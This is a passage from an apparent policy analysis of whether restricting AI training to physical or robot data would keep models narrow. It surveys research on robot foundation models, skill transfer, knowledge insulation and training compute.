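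Pretraining on human video can improve robot performance substantially. After researchers changed the tablecloth and lighting, a real robot's average success on four tasks was 67.5% with this pretraining and 2.5% without it. The same pretrained model scored only 14% on RoboDojo, a harder benchmark, so 50,000 hours of video were far from enough to produce a general household robot. Companies are already collecting more. Ma and colleagues cite Dyna-2, a model whose developers pretrained it on a million hours of first-person video and reported that its predictions of robot movements kept improving.

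Variety seems to matter as much as volume. In the same experiments, success rose faster when the researchers added new tasks and scenes along with the hours. Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained on a single source of human video made errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as one trained on a similar amount from several sources. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) gives a rule of thumb from earlier work on robot demonstrations that repeating the same scene and object stops helping after about fifty examples. This is why recordings of many ordinary chores can help a robot do a job that isn't among them. A rule that limited each model's training to recordings of its own job would therefore reduce robots' abilities far more than one that excluded only the web.

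### Hidden general training in video models

Most WAMs start from video models that already have broad training, though mostly on moving pictures, so they don't prove that robots can do without general training. *Being-H0.7* (2026) explains that developers choose these models because video contains information about motion and change that still images and captions lack. It names DreamZero, Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA as robot models that build on increasingly strong video models. The WAM in Yuan and colleagues' experiments starts from Wan2.1, a general video generator with 14 billion parameters. The WAM's advantage over the VLA doesn't show what a robot can learn from physical data alone, because both started from broadly trained models.

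A general video generator is probably less worrying than a general text model, so a capability rule might allow it. A training rule that bans web text but permits video would be harder to apply, because developers pair the training videos with text descriptions.

They also use general models to write that text. Yuan and colleagues had a VLM describe each clip in detail. When they replaced the descriptions with two words, a verb and an object, both of their models predicted robot movements less accurately. Most of the 50,000 hours that Ma and colleagues used came with captions written by a large language model. So a robot can depend on general AI even if its own weights were trained only on physical data.

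People could write the captions instead. Ma and colleagues used a collection of about 36 million clips. At one minute per caption, captioning them all would take 600,000 hours, or a year's work for 300 people. That would be affordable for a large company but not for a university laboratory. The restriction would make captioning slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

### Why both findings can be true

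Generalist (2026) calls vision-language training a "helpful crutch" while robot data is scarce, and expects developers with enough physical data to do better without it. This explanation fits most of the evidence. Web pretraining helped enormously in the controlled studies, which trained policies on small benchmark datasets. Generalist has hundreds of thousands of hours of physical data and says it no longer needs a vision-language model.

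A simple model shows how the benefit could fade. Suppose a web-trained start is worth as much as some fixed amount $W$ of extra physical data. If error follows the power law that Generalist found, then

$$\frac{\text{error from scratch}}{\text{error from a web-trained start}} = \left(1 + \frac{W}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If $W$ is 10,000 hours and $\alpha$ is 0.3, which are made-up numbers, a model trained from scratch on 100 hours of physical data makes four times as many errors as a pretrained one. With 10,000 hours it makes 23% more, and with 500,000 hours less than 1% more. With that much data, a developer might well prefer to start from random weights, since they allow complete control over the design.

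The calculation assumes that physical data can eventually replace everything the web provides. That is plausible for knowledge of shapes, weight and friction, since people constantly reveal these by handling objects. It is less plausible for the meaning of a warning label or the identity of someone in a photograph. For that kind of knowledge, the benefit of web training might not fade at all, however many hours of box folding a company records. The test of π0.5 supports this distinction, because leaving out web data hurt performance most on objects that were missing from the robot recordings.

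Physical recordings do contain some everyday knowledge, though. Someone wearing the company's devices at home will put the milk in the fridge and leave an unopened letter on the table, and a model could learn both habits without any text. Half a million hours of such behaviour might cover common situations quite well but still miss the rare ones, where accidents are most likely.

Generalist (2026) claims the opposite, that training from scratch "always wins" with enough data and computing power, but its results don't support a claim that strong. The only time the company is known to have removed its remaining borrowed parameters, the model got worse. The company had less data then, so the result is consistent with the crutch explanation but doesn't confirm it.

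### The missing experiment

No published comparison seems to settle whether robots need knowledge from general training. A comparison that could would train one network design on the same large collection of physical data from four starting points: random weights, an image encoder with no language training, a video model, and a full VLM. Researchers would repeat this with, say, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 hours of data to see whether the gaps close. The random-weight version would have to use nothing at all from general training.

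The choice of tasks matters as much as the amount of data. Packing phones would mostly test movement. Open-ended jobs in unfamiliar homes, with vague instructions and objects missing from the recordings, would test the knowledge that people expect a household robot to have. Researchers would need to score failures of movement, such as dropping a bottle of bleach, separately from failures of judgement, such as putting the bottle in the fridge.

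If the random-weight models caught up on everything, a training rule could allow excellent robots, and the main objection to the proposal's third premise would fail. If they caught up only on movement, the rule would still allow good factory and warehouse robots but would hold back household ones. Supporters would find it especially useful if an image encoder did as well as a full VLM, because they could then permit broad visual training and prohibit training on text.

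Few organisations could run this experiment. Generalist has enough data, but a comparison that favoured VLMs would embarrass it, and a university would struggle to collect even 100,000 hours. A government considering a robots-only restriction could pay for the experiment, and the expense would be very small compared with the losses from banning the wrong models.

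## Whether robot skills transfer to new tasks, objects and bodies

Developers want a single model that can do almost any manual job with almost any robot. A robots-only restriction seems to assume that robots will stay specialised, with one model folding shirts and another packing phones. The closer developers get to that single model, the more useful the permitted robots would be, and the harder it becomes to call them narrow AI.

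### New robot bodies

Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration that pooled robot recordings from many laboratories, was an important early attempt to share skills between robots. Later models, including π0.5, learned partly from this collection. But Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAP* that it covers only a few dozen types of robot. Adding another type means buying or building one, which costs much more than filming in another kitchen. Models trained on such collections usually failed on a robot they had never controlled, even if it differed from a familiar one only in its gripper or the position of its wrist camera.

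Zha and colleagues suspected the problem was how these models represent movement. Developers usually teach a vision-language model (VLM) to output movements as arbitrary codes, unrelated to what it learned from text. In LAP, a program converts each recorded movement into a phrase such as "move forward 5 cm", and the VLM learns to predict the phrase. A smaller action expert learns the exact movements and controls the robot.

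The researchers tested the resulting model, LAP-3B, on three robot arms that weren't in its training data. One was a familiar make with a new gripper and camera position, and the other two were different makes. Each arm attempted two tasks 20 times, such as sorting objects into a basket or pouring from a bowl, and only complete successes counted. LAP-3B succeeded more than half the time on average. Every publicly released vision-language-action model (VLA) in the comparison scored zero, including a version of π0.5 that did as well as LAP-3B on a robot both had trained on.

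LAP-3B also did about twice as well as the best earlier training method when both used the same network and recordings, so the improvement must come mostly from describing movements in words. This poses a difficulty for a strict training rule, because the method relies on what a VLM has already learned about language. The test was fairly easy in one respect, since all the robots were single arms with grippers.

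Another way to transfer skills is to let ordinary software handle the robot's body. In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a set of axes on the wrist-camera image, centred on the tip of the gripper, and give a general VLM the distance to the nearest surface. The VLM writes the next movement as text, giving a direction, a distance in centimetres, a rotation and a gripper opening. Conventional geometry code then calculates the joint angles.

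Researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.8-27B, a general vision-language model, on recordings from an arm with six joints, then used it to control a different arm with seven. Average success on six tasks, including folding a T-shirt and hanging a cup on a peg, was 63.9% on the first arm and 62.2% on the second, and no task changed by more than four percentage points. The transfer was nearly perfect, but the design made it easier than it sounds because code handles most of the differences between the two arms.

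The controller is also about as far from narrow AI as a robot controller can be. In a separate test on easier tasks, Yi and colleagues used the VLM with no robot training, and it succeeded 79.4% of the time. When they turned off its step-by-step reasoning, success fell to 11.7%. Reasoning clearly matters for a model that has to work out the movements without robot training, although stronger reasoning didn't reliably improve the policies Lin and colleagues trained on robot recordings.

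Transfer worked much less well with a larger change of body in *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on about 6,400 hours of recordings from nine kinds of body, including human hands. The model predicts how the wrist and the point of grasp should move in the camera's view, and a second network converts this into commands for the particular robot. When the researchers replaced a two-armed robot with one of a different make in simulation, the model succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with an average of about 89% on the whole benchmark with the original robot. Predicting the hand's movement is evidently not enough if the model can't work out how an unfamiliar arm should produce it.

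Tools may be easier to change than arms. Generalist AI's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* describes training GEN-1, the model that learned almost entirely from physical data, with about 9,000 variations of grippers and tools. To estimate how unfamiliar a new tool was, the company fine-tuned the model to use it and measured how much the weights changed,

$$\frac{\lVert W_{\text{ft}} - W_0 \rVert}{\lVert W_0 \rVert}$$

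where $W_0$ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and $W_{\text{ft}}$ for those afterwards. The changes ranged from 2.5% to 11.4%, and a power screwdriver required more than a pair of tongs. In a demonstration, staff swapped the tool in the middle of a task, and the model found another way to reach the same goal. The company gives no success rates for this, and it expects some tools to teach the model very little. Still, this is more flexible than the specialised programs that *GraspGen-X* reviews. *GraspGen-X* (2026) notes that existing programs for choosing a grasp need retraining whenever the gripper changes.

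### From human hands to robots

People can record far more manual work than robots can, so it would be especially valuable if robots could learn from recordings of people. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 14 hours of recordings from people wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. Software tracked their hand positions, and the researchers treated each hand as another robot gripper. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mixture of these recordings and robot recordings of similar tasks. Each test included something that only the people had demonstrated.

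| Task | What only the people had demonstrated | Score with robot recordings only | Score with human recordings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting the eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg result is the most interesting because the robot learned from people to sort the eggs, not just to hold them better. Without the human recordings, it could handle eggs but put them in the cartons at random.

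This transfer from human recordings appeared only after broad robot training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that had already trained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available variety of scenes and tasks. The human recordings didn't help at 25% or below but helped a lot at 75% or above, and they helped most when the earlier training also included other types of robot. On the dresser task, adding human recordings to a less broadly trained model may have made it worse, which would be negative transfer.

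The researchers also examined how the model internally represented recordings of human and robot movements. With little robot training, the two sets of representations were separate, but they overlapped more as training broadened. This is a plausible explanation for the threshold, though it doesn't prove that the overlap caused the improvement. If abilities appear at thresholds like this, regulators can't easily use tests of one robot model to predict how general the next will be.

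### Unfamiliar homes

A robot that can clean one kitchen may fail in another with different drawers, dishes and lighting. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested their model in three real homes that weren't in its training data. The model controlled two-armed wheeled robots that had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes. The researchers scored the share of steps completed, so a robot that moved half the dishes got about 50%. They report that the model did consistently well in all three homes.

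Wheeled robots doing housework supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training, or about 400 hours of data from some 100 homes. The rest came from arms fixed in place in other homes, various robots in laboratories, written labels for the steps of a task, and web data. Leaving out the data from either the fixed arms or the laboratory robots made the model significantly worse, and leaving out both made it worse still.

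Black and colleagues also varied the number of homes and other locations in the wheeled-robot recordings from three to 104. Performance generally improved with more locations, and with 104 the model did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes. But variety of surroundings wasn't enough by itself, because a model trained on the same 104 locations without any of the other sources did far worse.

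π0.5 chooses each step of a job for itself, and it did slightly better this way than when a human expert chose the steps. It did worst when GPT-4, which had no robot training, chose them. GPT-4 is now a very old model, but the result gives the restriction's supporters some encouragement, because it illustrates that a planner trained for housework can beat a more general one at housework. However, leaving out web data made π0.5 significantly worse at choosing steps, so its success as a planner depended partly on general training.

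### Driving, walking and flying

There is much less evidence of transfer between different kinds of physical activity. Recordings from fixed arms helped π0.5, which controls wheels as well as arms, but they can only have taught it to handle objects, not to drive. Kareer and colleagues used people's head movements as they walked around to estimate how a robot's base should move, but their comparisons don't separate the effect of the head movements from that of the hand movements.

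Black and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Ria Doshi and others that uses one policy for manipulation, navigation, locomotion and aviation. However, a single network can control both a drone and an arm without training on one improving its control of the other. To measure transfer, researchers would have to train the same drone policy with and without arm recordings and compare how well each version flies.

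The benefits of transfer may be only modest. A drone could use what a robot arm's model has learned about shapes and distances, but not much of what it has learned about grip and friction. Training on unrelated activities can also hurt performance, as sometimes happened when StarVLA-α was also trained on robot recordings that didn't match the target tasks. A lack of transfer wouldn't be a serious problem for a robots-only restriction, though, because companies could keep building separate models for cars, drones and household robots, as they mostly do now.

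### Learning from one demonstration

Generalist AI's *GEN-1* explains that the model needed an hour of robot recordings for each new task, and that these recordings also had to teach it to control the robot. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a later model that can sometimes carry out a new task using a recording of only 3 to 12 seconds. The model keeps 30 seconds of video, sensor readings and movements in its working memory. An operator inserts the recording of the task into this memory, and the rest holds current data from the robot. The model then predicts the next movements, and so carries out the demonstrated task with the objects in front of it.

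The model's weights don't change during this process. Language models do something similar when they pick up a pattern from an example in a prompt. The company says it didn't train GEN-1.5 specifically to learn this way.

On ten tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration. Success rose to 83% after ten updates to the model's weights, based on five minutes of recordings per task. These updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model already had most of the necessary skill.

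The company also reports that the robot improvised. After brief training on brushing a block into a bowl, the robot used a banana as a brush. When staff gave it a dustpan, it lifted the block with the pan and tipped it into the bowl, although the company knew of no example of this in the training data. After separate demonstrations of opening a pouch and taking out the money, it could also do both in one continuous action.

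The company chose which examples to publish, and it admits that the tasks are simple and short, that success rates are modest, and that skills learned from a single demonstration are more fragile than those learned through fine-tuning. Even so, a model that can attempt an unfamiliar job within seconds is much more general than the specialised robots that the restriction seems to be based on.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with a different method. In *HOST*, they taught a two-armed robot new tasks from one video of a person. Their system estimates how far through the task the robot is, predicts what its cameras should see next, and works out the movements that would produce that view. It averaged 62% success on tasks that required skills absent from its training data, and was ready to start an average of 29 seconds after the process began. The best conventional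 model in the comparison reached 56% after fine-tuning on 50 robot demonstrations of each task. Each set of 50 took more than four hours to collect and use.

### Where transfer fails

Robots do much worse on a new task if nobody demonstrates it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best model given only a written instruction succeeded about 17% of the time. The model π0.7 can sometimes combine familiar skills to use a new kitchen appliance, but Ai and colleagues describe this as only the "first signs" of the ability.

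Small changes to a familiar task can also cause failures. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on six simple tasks, using 50 demonstrations of each, and varied the objects' positions across the demonstrations. They then tested the models with new combinations of position, orientation and colour.

| Model | Success in the original tests | Success after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 40.2% |
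| GR00T N1.6 | 95.6% | 37.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 88.9% | 28.1% |
| π0-FAST | 85.6% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B, with no robot training | 79.4% | 77.3% |

The general VLM's performance barely fell, probably because it had already seen objects in every position and colour on the web. This is good evidence that general visual knowledge is useful. But Yi and colleagues designed the method that did best, and its success fell to zero when they removed either the axes in the image or the distance measurements.

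In simulation, Xu and colleagues' model succeeded 98.9% of the time after a change of lighting, but only 51.2% after a change of camera. A company that installs robots in thousands of homes can put the cameras in the same place on each robot, so this weakness may matter less than the trouble with moved objects.

Precise contact remains hard even with training. Yi and colleagues' fine-tuned VLM reliably closed a laptop and picked up a cucumber, but it put a ring on a peg only 56.7% of the time and hung up a cup 43.3% of the time. A VLA with extensive robot training did about equally well on these two tasks, so the difficulty isn't limited to general models. Zha and colleagues haven't tested LAP-3B on tasks that require very fast reactions or extreme precision. In homes, π0.5 struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets, and its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it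 was supposed to wipe.

Long jobs combine all these problems. If a job has $n$ steps and the robot completes each with probability $p$, its chance of finishing without a mistake is

$$P = p^n$$

A robot that succeeds at each step 83% of the time would get through ten steps only 16% of the time, compared with 90% if it succeeded at each step 99% of the time. Multiplying the per-step rates somewhat underestimates success, because robots can often notice a mistake and try again. But they can also get stuck. π0.5 sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away, and it has little memory of where it left objects in other rooms.

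Teaching a robot one job after another also does not always make it more general. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the strongest conventional model on new tasks, its performance on tasks it had already mastered fell to 43%. Their system avoided this negative transfer because it learns new tasks without changing its weights.

### General in manual work and narrow elsewhere

Manual work is a very large domain, and a model can be general within it and still be narrow AI in the sense that matters for the restriction. GEN-1.5 is the best example. It can learn to open a jar or unzip a pouch from a single demonstration, but its output is hand movements, and there is no reason to think it could write a program or persuade people. The company reports no tests outside physical tasks, so this is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

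Some versatile robot models, however, are built on general-purpose models. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 combines Gemma 3, with four billion parameters, and an action expert with 860 million, so more than four-fifths of the model began as a general language model. Yi and colleagues' controller is a general VLM with extra training. An inspector who watched a robot fold laundry would learn almost nothing about which kind of model it was using.

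Supporters also can't use Aguirre's measure of generality unchanged, because GEN-1.5 would score far higher on it than a warehouse robot, even though GEN-1.5 would probably be no better at hacking or chemistry. They need a measure that covers only intellectual tasks.

Such a measure would give up one benefit of specialised robots, which Vermeer and colleagues expect to do limited harm if hacked. A robot that can learn almost any short task from a demonstration offers much less of this protection, because its owner could teach it something dangerous in 12 seconds without retraining it. The refusal training that worked on π0 taught the model to reject harmful written instructions, so it may not stop a robot from copying a harmful demonstration.

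## Whether training on physical tasks produces general cognitive ability

GEN-1.5 seems to be general only within manual work, but a far larger model trained the same way might have broader abilities. That possibility matters more for safety than whether web text helps robots, because a rule limiting training to physical tasks would permit such a model even if it were dangerous. Robot development could also bring general AI closer by supplying network designs, chips and money that other developers can use, even if no robot model becomes intelligent.

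### The embodiment hypothesis

The best-known reason to expect general ability from robots comes from research on infants. In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), Linda Smith and Michael Gasser describe the embodiment hypothesis, the idea that intelligence emerges as an agent interacts with its surroundings through its senses and movements. A baby who drops a spoon sees it fall, hears it land, and can learn that letting go caused both. Smith and Gasser thought designers of intelligent machines should copy this process. But they also recommend contact with other people and learning a language, so they don't claim that handling objects is enough.

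Alt and colleagues describe a more modest claim, accepted by many cognitive scientists and roboticists, that having a body makes some abilities, such as intuitive physics, more efficient to learn. Supporters of a robots-only restriction could accept this too, since a sense of how cups tip over is of little use in hacking. Alt and colleagues also raise the more worrying possibility that training on much more real-world data, or letting robots learn by trial and error, could cause a sudden jump in ability that carries over to non-physical tasks.

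Häon and Stocking of the Physical AI Safety Institute suggest that a body combined with the right learning algorithm might allow efficient, humanlike learning, in which case the first artificial general intelligence could be a robot model. They call this idea speculative.

Evidence from people is mixed. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) notes that adults' reasoning is largely separate from their skill with language, so a model that never learned from text might still learn to reason. But children with spinal muscular atrophy, many of whom can hardly move from infancy, generally develop normal intelligence, which is evidence against the idea that intelligence requires a body. Language models are stronger evidence against it, because they learned to program and do mathematics mainly from text. Neither case shows whether physical experience can also produce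 these abilities, and training experiments are better evidence on that question than child development is.

### Adding robot data to a model that can already reason

If physical experience improves general reasoning, a vision-language model (VLM) should do better on ordinary tests after training on robot data. Hancock, Wu and colleagues came close to testing this in *Actions as Language* (2025), using a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They used Gemini to turn recordings of a robot arm into text, much as LAP does, then fine-tuned Gemma on that text with LoRA to protect its existing abilities. Any benefit from the robot data therefore had a good chance of showing up in Gemma's test scores.

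Gemma's scores rose on three of 12 tests of understanding images and fell on the other nine. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions from six disciplines, its score fell from 46.0% to 42.7%. Its score rose from 55.1% to 58.3% on questions about charts, which have little to do with robot arms. But it fell from 50.6% to 43.3% on RealWorldQA, a test about photographs of everyday scenes, where physical experience ought to help most. The recordings came from one type of arm, and training on a much larger and more varied set might give better results.

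Other developers train VLMs on questions about the physical world instead of on movements. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) describes a model that Xiaomi trained first on questions about robot tasks, such as where to put an object down, and then on questions about driving, such as what a pedestrian will do next. The model did especially well on tests of where and how a robot could handle objects. But those tests cover the same kinds of question as the training, so the scores aren't evidence that its general reasoning improved.

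*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) compares the general ability of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model specialised in physical reasoning, with that of other leading models on MMMU, science questions and coding. It scored about the same as other models of its class. Without a version of the model that lacked the physical training, nobody can tell whether that training slightly helped or hurt, but it evidently didn't cause a large improvement.

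Correlations across models are weaker evidence. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) found that vision-language models with better spatial reasoning also tend to do better on questions about robot tasks, mainly among the strongest models. But a generally stronger model would do better at both, so the result doesn't show that either skill improves the other.

### What a model can learn from Snake

Simple games have produced the clearest gains in reasoning. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, on two of them. In Snake, the model steers a snake towards apples on a ten-by-ten grid while avoiding collisions. In Rotation, it decides from two pictures whether a 3D object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for right answers) and saw no worked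 maths problems during this training. The researchers also trained a copy by imitation on the same Snake data.

| Test | Before | Snake, by imitation | Snake, by trial and error | Both games, by trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with pictures | 47.7% | 38.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 32.1% | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks | 54.9% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.7% |

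After training on both games, the model's MMMU score rose from 54.3% to 58.0%, or about 33 more correct answers out of 900. On a harder version of MMMU, it gained only 0.4 points.

The large gains on geometry and blocks are somewhat less impressive than they look, because both subjects resemble the tasks in the games and part of the improvement may come from giving answers in the right format. On one of the geometry tests, the original Qwen model scored 45.6%, while another developer's version of it, trained on maths problems, scored 3.8%. Maths training is very unlikely to have removed that much geometry ability, which suggests that answer format can strongly affect the scores.

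The smaller gain in maths depended heavily on language. The training prompts included reasoning suggestions written by GPT-4o, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple. Without them, training on Snake raised the maths score by only 0.3 points instead of 1.7. When the researchers replaced pictures of the board with text descriptions, the model kept about four-fifths of its overall improvement. It seems mostly to have used the game to practise reasoning in language, which it could already do, and a robot policy that outputs only joint positions doesn't get that practice.

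Most robots learn by imitation, the training method that lowered the model's maths score by almost ten points. The result for trial and error would be more relevant to a robot that reasons in words and earns rewards for success. The vision-language-action model (VLA) in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* already does the first, writing out its reasoning between movements. If physical training does improve general reasoning, robots that do both are probably the first place to look for the effect.

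### How training on movements damages language

Ordinary robot training harms a VLM much more than Hancock and colleagues' method does. They also tested OpenVLA, whose developers had fine-tuned all the weights of an older VLM, Prismatic, on robot recordings. OpenVLA scored 26.3% on MMMU, about what guessing would give, compared with 35.0% for Prismatic. On questions about writing in photographs, OpenVLA scored zero, compared with Prismatic's 42.5%. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a standard robot-trained version of a Qwen model could no longer hold a coherent conversation, even without images.

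A model that scores zero on a test may still have the knowledge being tested. If it has learned to answer everything with movement codes, it will fail a reading test even if it can still read. *LangForce* cites an explanation of this kind, "spurious forgetting", in which robot training overwrites the links between images and words. If that is right, further training might restore some of the lost ability, so robot training alone may not keep a model narrow.

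Robot developers regard the loss as a defect. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, traced part of it to the action expert, the smaller network that produces the movements. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The action expert starts with random weights, so its first movements are nonsense. When the gradients of its errors pass back into the VLM, training alters VLM weights that already worked well, to compensate for the untrained action expert. The robot may then fail to follow instructions. A robot running π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

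The remedy, knowledge insulation, blocks those gradients. The action expert still receives the VLM's internal features, but its errors have no effect on the VLM:

$$\nabla_{\theta_{\text{VLM}}} L_{\text{expert}} = 0$$

where $\theta_{\text{VLM}}$ stands for the VLM's weights and $L_{\text{expert}}$ for the action expert's error. As *FineART* (2026) points out, this changes which weights learn from an error without changing what the model computes. The VLM still has to learn about movement, so developers give it a separate exercise. It predicts the same movements as codes, in the way a language model predicts words, and it continues to practise on ordinary images and text.

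Freezing the VLM would protect it even better, but web training alone doesn't give it the features that the action expert needs. In Driess and colleagues' shirt-folding test, the frozen version scored 0%. Insulation makes training about 20% more compute-intensive, but the model learns so much faster that training takes less time overall. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing tables.

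Other developers protect the VLM for their own reasons. *LabVLA* (2026) uses insulation in a laboratory robot because direct training made the model worse at following instructions about rare instruments. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) mixes in general images and text, which make up 3.4% of its training tokens. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes systems that train the two parts separately. In one, the VLM's output appears as marks on the camera image that show where the gripper should go next, and the action expert works from the marked image. Forgetting can also make a model worse at robot work. *VLAFlow* (2026) found that training all of a model's weights only on movements, using recordings from varied robots, can harm its performance on later tasks that differ from those recordings.

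These methods mostly preserve the abilities a robot needs, which fall far short of general reasoning. Driess and colleagues tested whether robots followed instructions and coped with new objects, but didn't test maths or programming. π0.5 was trained partly on web data, but in Hancock and colleagues' tests it scored only 24.0% on MMMU and 10.0% on reading text in photographs.

These results are mildly reassuring for supporters of a robots-only restriction. Training on movements tends to reduce a model's general ability, and there is little sign that it adds any. But every model in these experiments was first trained on web data, so it already had general ability that could be reduced. The results are weak evidence about a model that starts from random weights and learns everything from physical experience, which is closer to what the embodiment hypothesis describes.

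### One design for words and movements

Developers can reuse a robot model's design even if the model can't program. Most language models and VLAs are transformers, networks that process a sequence of equal-length lists of numbers called vectors. An encoder turns each word, patch of an image or set of joint angles into a vector. The network learns which other items in the sequence to draw on when it makes a prediction. These calculations are the same whether an item began as a word or a set of joint angles.

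In 2022, DeepMind trained Gato, a transformer of about 1.2 billion parameters, to perform 604 tasks with a single set of weights. It played Atari games, captioned images, chatted, and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. The fact that one network could do all of these things doesn't show that learning one skill improves another. Most of Gato's training data came from games, simulated bodies and robots, yet its conversation was poor. That counts slightly against the idea that physical skill leads easily to general ability, though Gato was tiny by current standards.

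Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, are equally flexible. Many action experts use a close relative called flow matching. During training, a program mixes a recorded chunk of movements $a$ with random noise $\omega$,

$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the real movements). The network sees the mixture and learns to predict the difference $\omega - a$, which it can then use to turn pure noise into movements. If $a$ were the pixels of a photograph, the same procedure would train an image generator. Reinforcement learning is also indifferent to subject matter. It needs only a choice of actions and a reward, so it can train a model to play Snake, close a gripper or solve equations.

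So far, robotics researchers have mostly borrowed ideas from work on text and images. Driess and colleagues tried a design that others had developed for generating images, and their movement codes rely on a standard method for splitting text into tokens. Ideas from robotics could also be used in text and image models, but Alt and colleagues expect advanced physical AI to need different architectures and training from language models. If they are right, some improvements made for robots would be of little use for text.

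### A head start for language models

If a robot model's trained weights gave a language model a head start, those weights would be a more valuable by-product than designs. In the experiments that come closest to testing this, researchers first trained language models on sequences that contain no language, a stage they call pre-pretraining. None of these experiments used robot data.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), a language model is first trained to predict how a 12-by-12 grid changes. Each cell has one of ten values, and a small random network updates it according to its neighbours. To predict the next grid, the model has to infer the hidden rule, somewhat as a robot model has to infer how objects behave. Training on 164 million tokens of this data reduced the model's later perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text,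 by up to 6% and made language learning up to 1.6 times as fast.

The effect on reasoning was uneven. With 32 attempts at each problem, a model with 1.6 billion parameters solved 36.6% of school maths problems without the grids and 37.9% with them. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts each, its score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained models on piano music, artificial grammars, cellular automata or protein sequences before training them on text in three languages. The best models needed about 60% as many tokens, including the non-language ones, to predict text as well as a model trained on text alone. But scores on language tests changed by only about one percentage point, and extra English text helped far more than any of the non-language data.

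Stern and colleagues question even the claim of faster learning. They first reproduced most of the grids' benefit, with 5.4% lower perplexity. But the gap between the pre-pretrained model and the ordinary one closed when they gave the word vectors smaller random starting values, which improved the ordinary model more. When all models used the same total computation, those trained partly on non-language data never predicted text better than those trained only on text.

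They also tested adding the non-language training to a fixed amount of text. This comparison is more relevant to a company that already owns a robot model when a restriction ends, because it has already paid for the physical training. The extra training helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage had disappeared by one billion, and leading language models train on trillions. Once text training began, the models also forgot much of what they had learned from the artificial data, similar to how VLMs forget language when they learn to move.

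The dispute isn't fully settled, because Lee and colleagues tested models with only up to three billion parameters, and Stern and colleagues only up to 881 million. Robot recordings are also much richer than coloured grids or piano notes. On present evidence, though, a robot model would probably save the developer of a large language model very little.

### What robot development would leave for general AI

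Methods are probably the most important thing that a robot industry would pass on to other kinds of AI. Häon and Stocking argue that robot data is so scarce, and mistakes so expensive, that companies have strong reasons to invent AI that learns from few examples, works reliably on its own and keeps learning on the job. Current language models are weak in these areas, so the same inventions could improve them. Häon and Stocking compare this to how limited access to advanced chips led developers to find more efficient ways to train language models.

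The argument is plausible but still a forecast. Language models could already do something similar to GEN-1.5's learning from a single demonstration, so that ability may not be an early example of what the argument predicts.

Computing power could grow as well. A common approximation for training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Suppose a model with six billion parameters learns from 500,000 hours of video, at ten frames a second and 256 tokens a frame. That comes to about 4.6 trillion tokens and $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what outside estimates give for GPT-4. With the 100 million hours that Yao thinks robots may need, the same model would take $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is more than GPT-4. The frame rate and token count are only illustrative, and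 developers can reduce both. But a robot industry working on that scale would have data centres large enough to train a fairly capable general model.

| Resource | While the restriction held | If it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their chips | They would keep growing, probably more slowly than now | Companies could switch them to general models almost at once |
| Chips on board robots | They would multiply with the robots | They could run small general models, but are too scattered to train large ones easily |
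| Methods | They would keep improving, especially for learning from little data | Developers could try many of them on text within weeks |
| Staff | Robot teams would keep their skill with large networks but lose practice with chatbots | Most could return to general AI quickly |
| Capital | More of it would go to robot makers | Cash could move easily, but robot factories couldn't |
| Robot recordings and trained weights | They would grow quickly | They would probably be of little use for programming or research |

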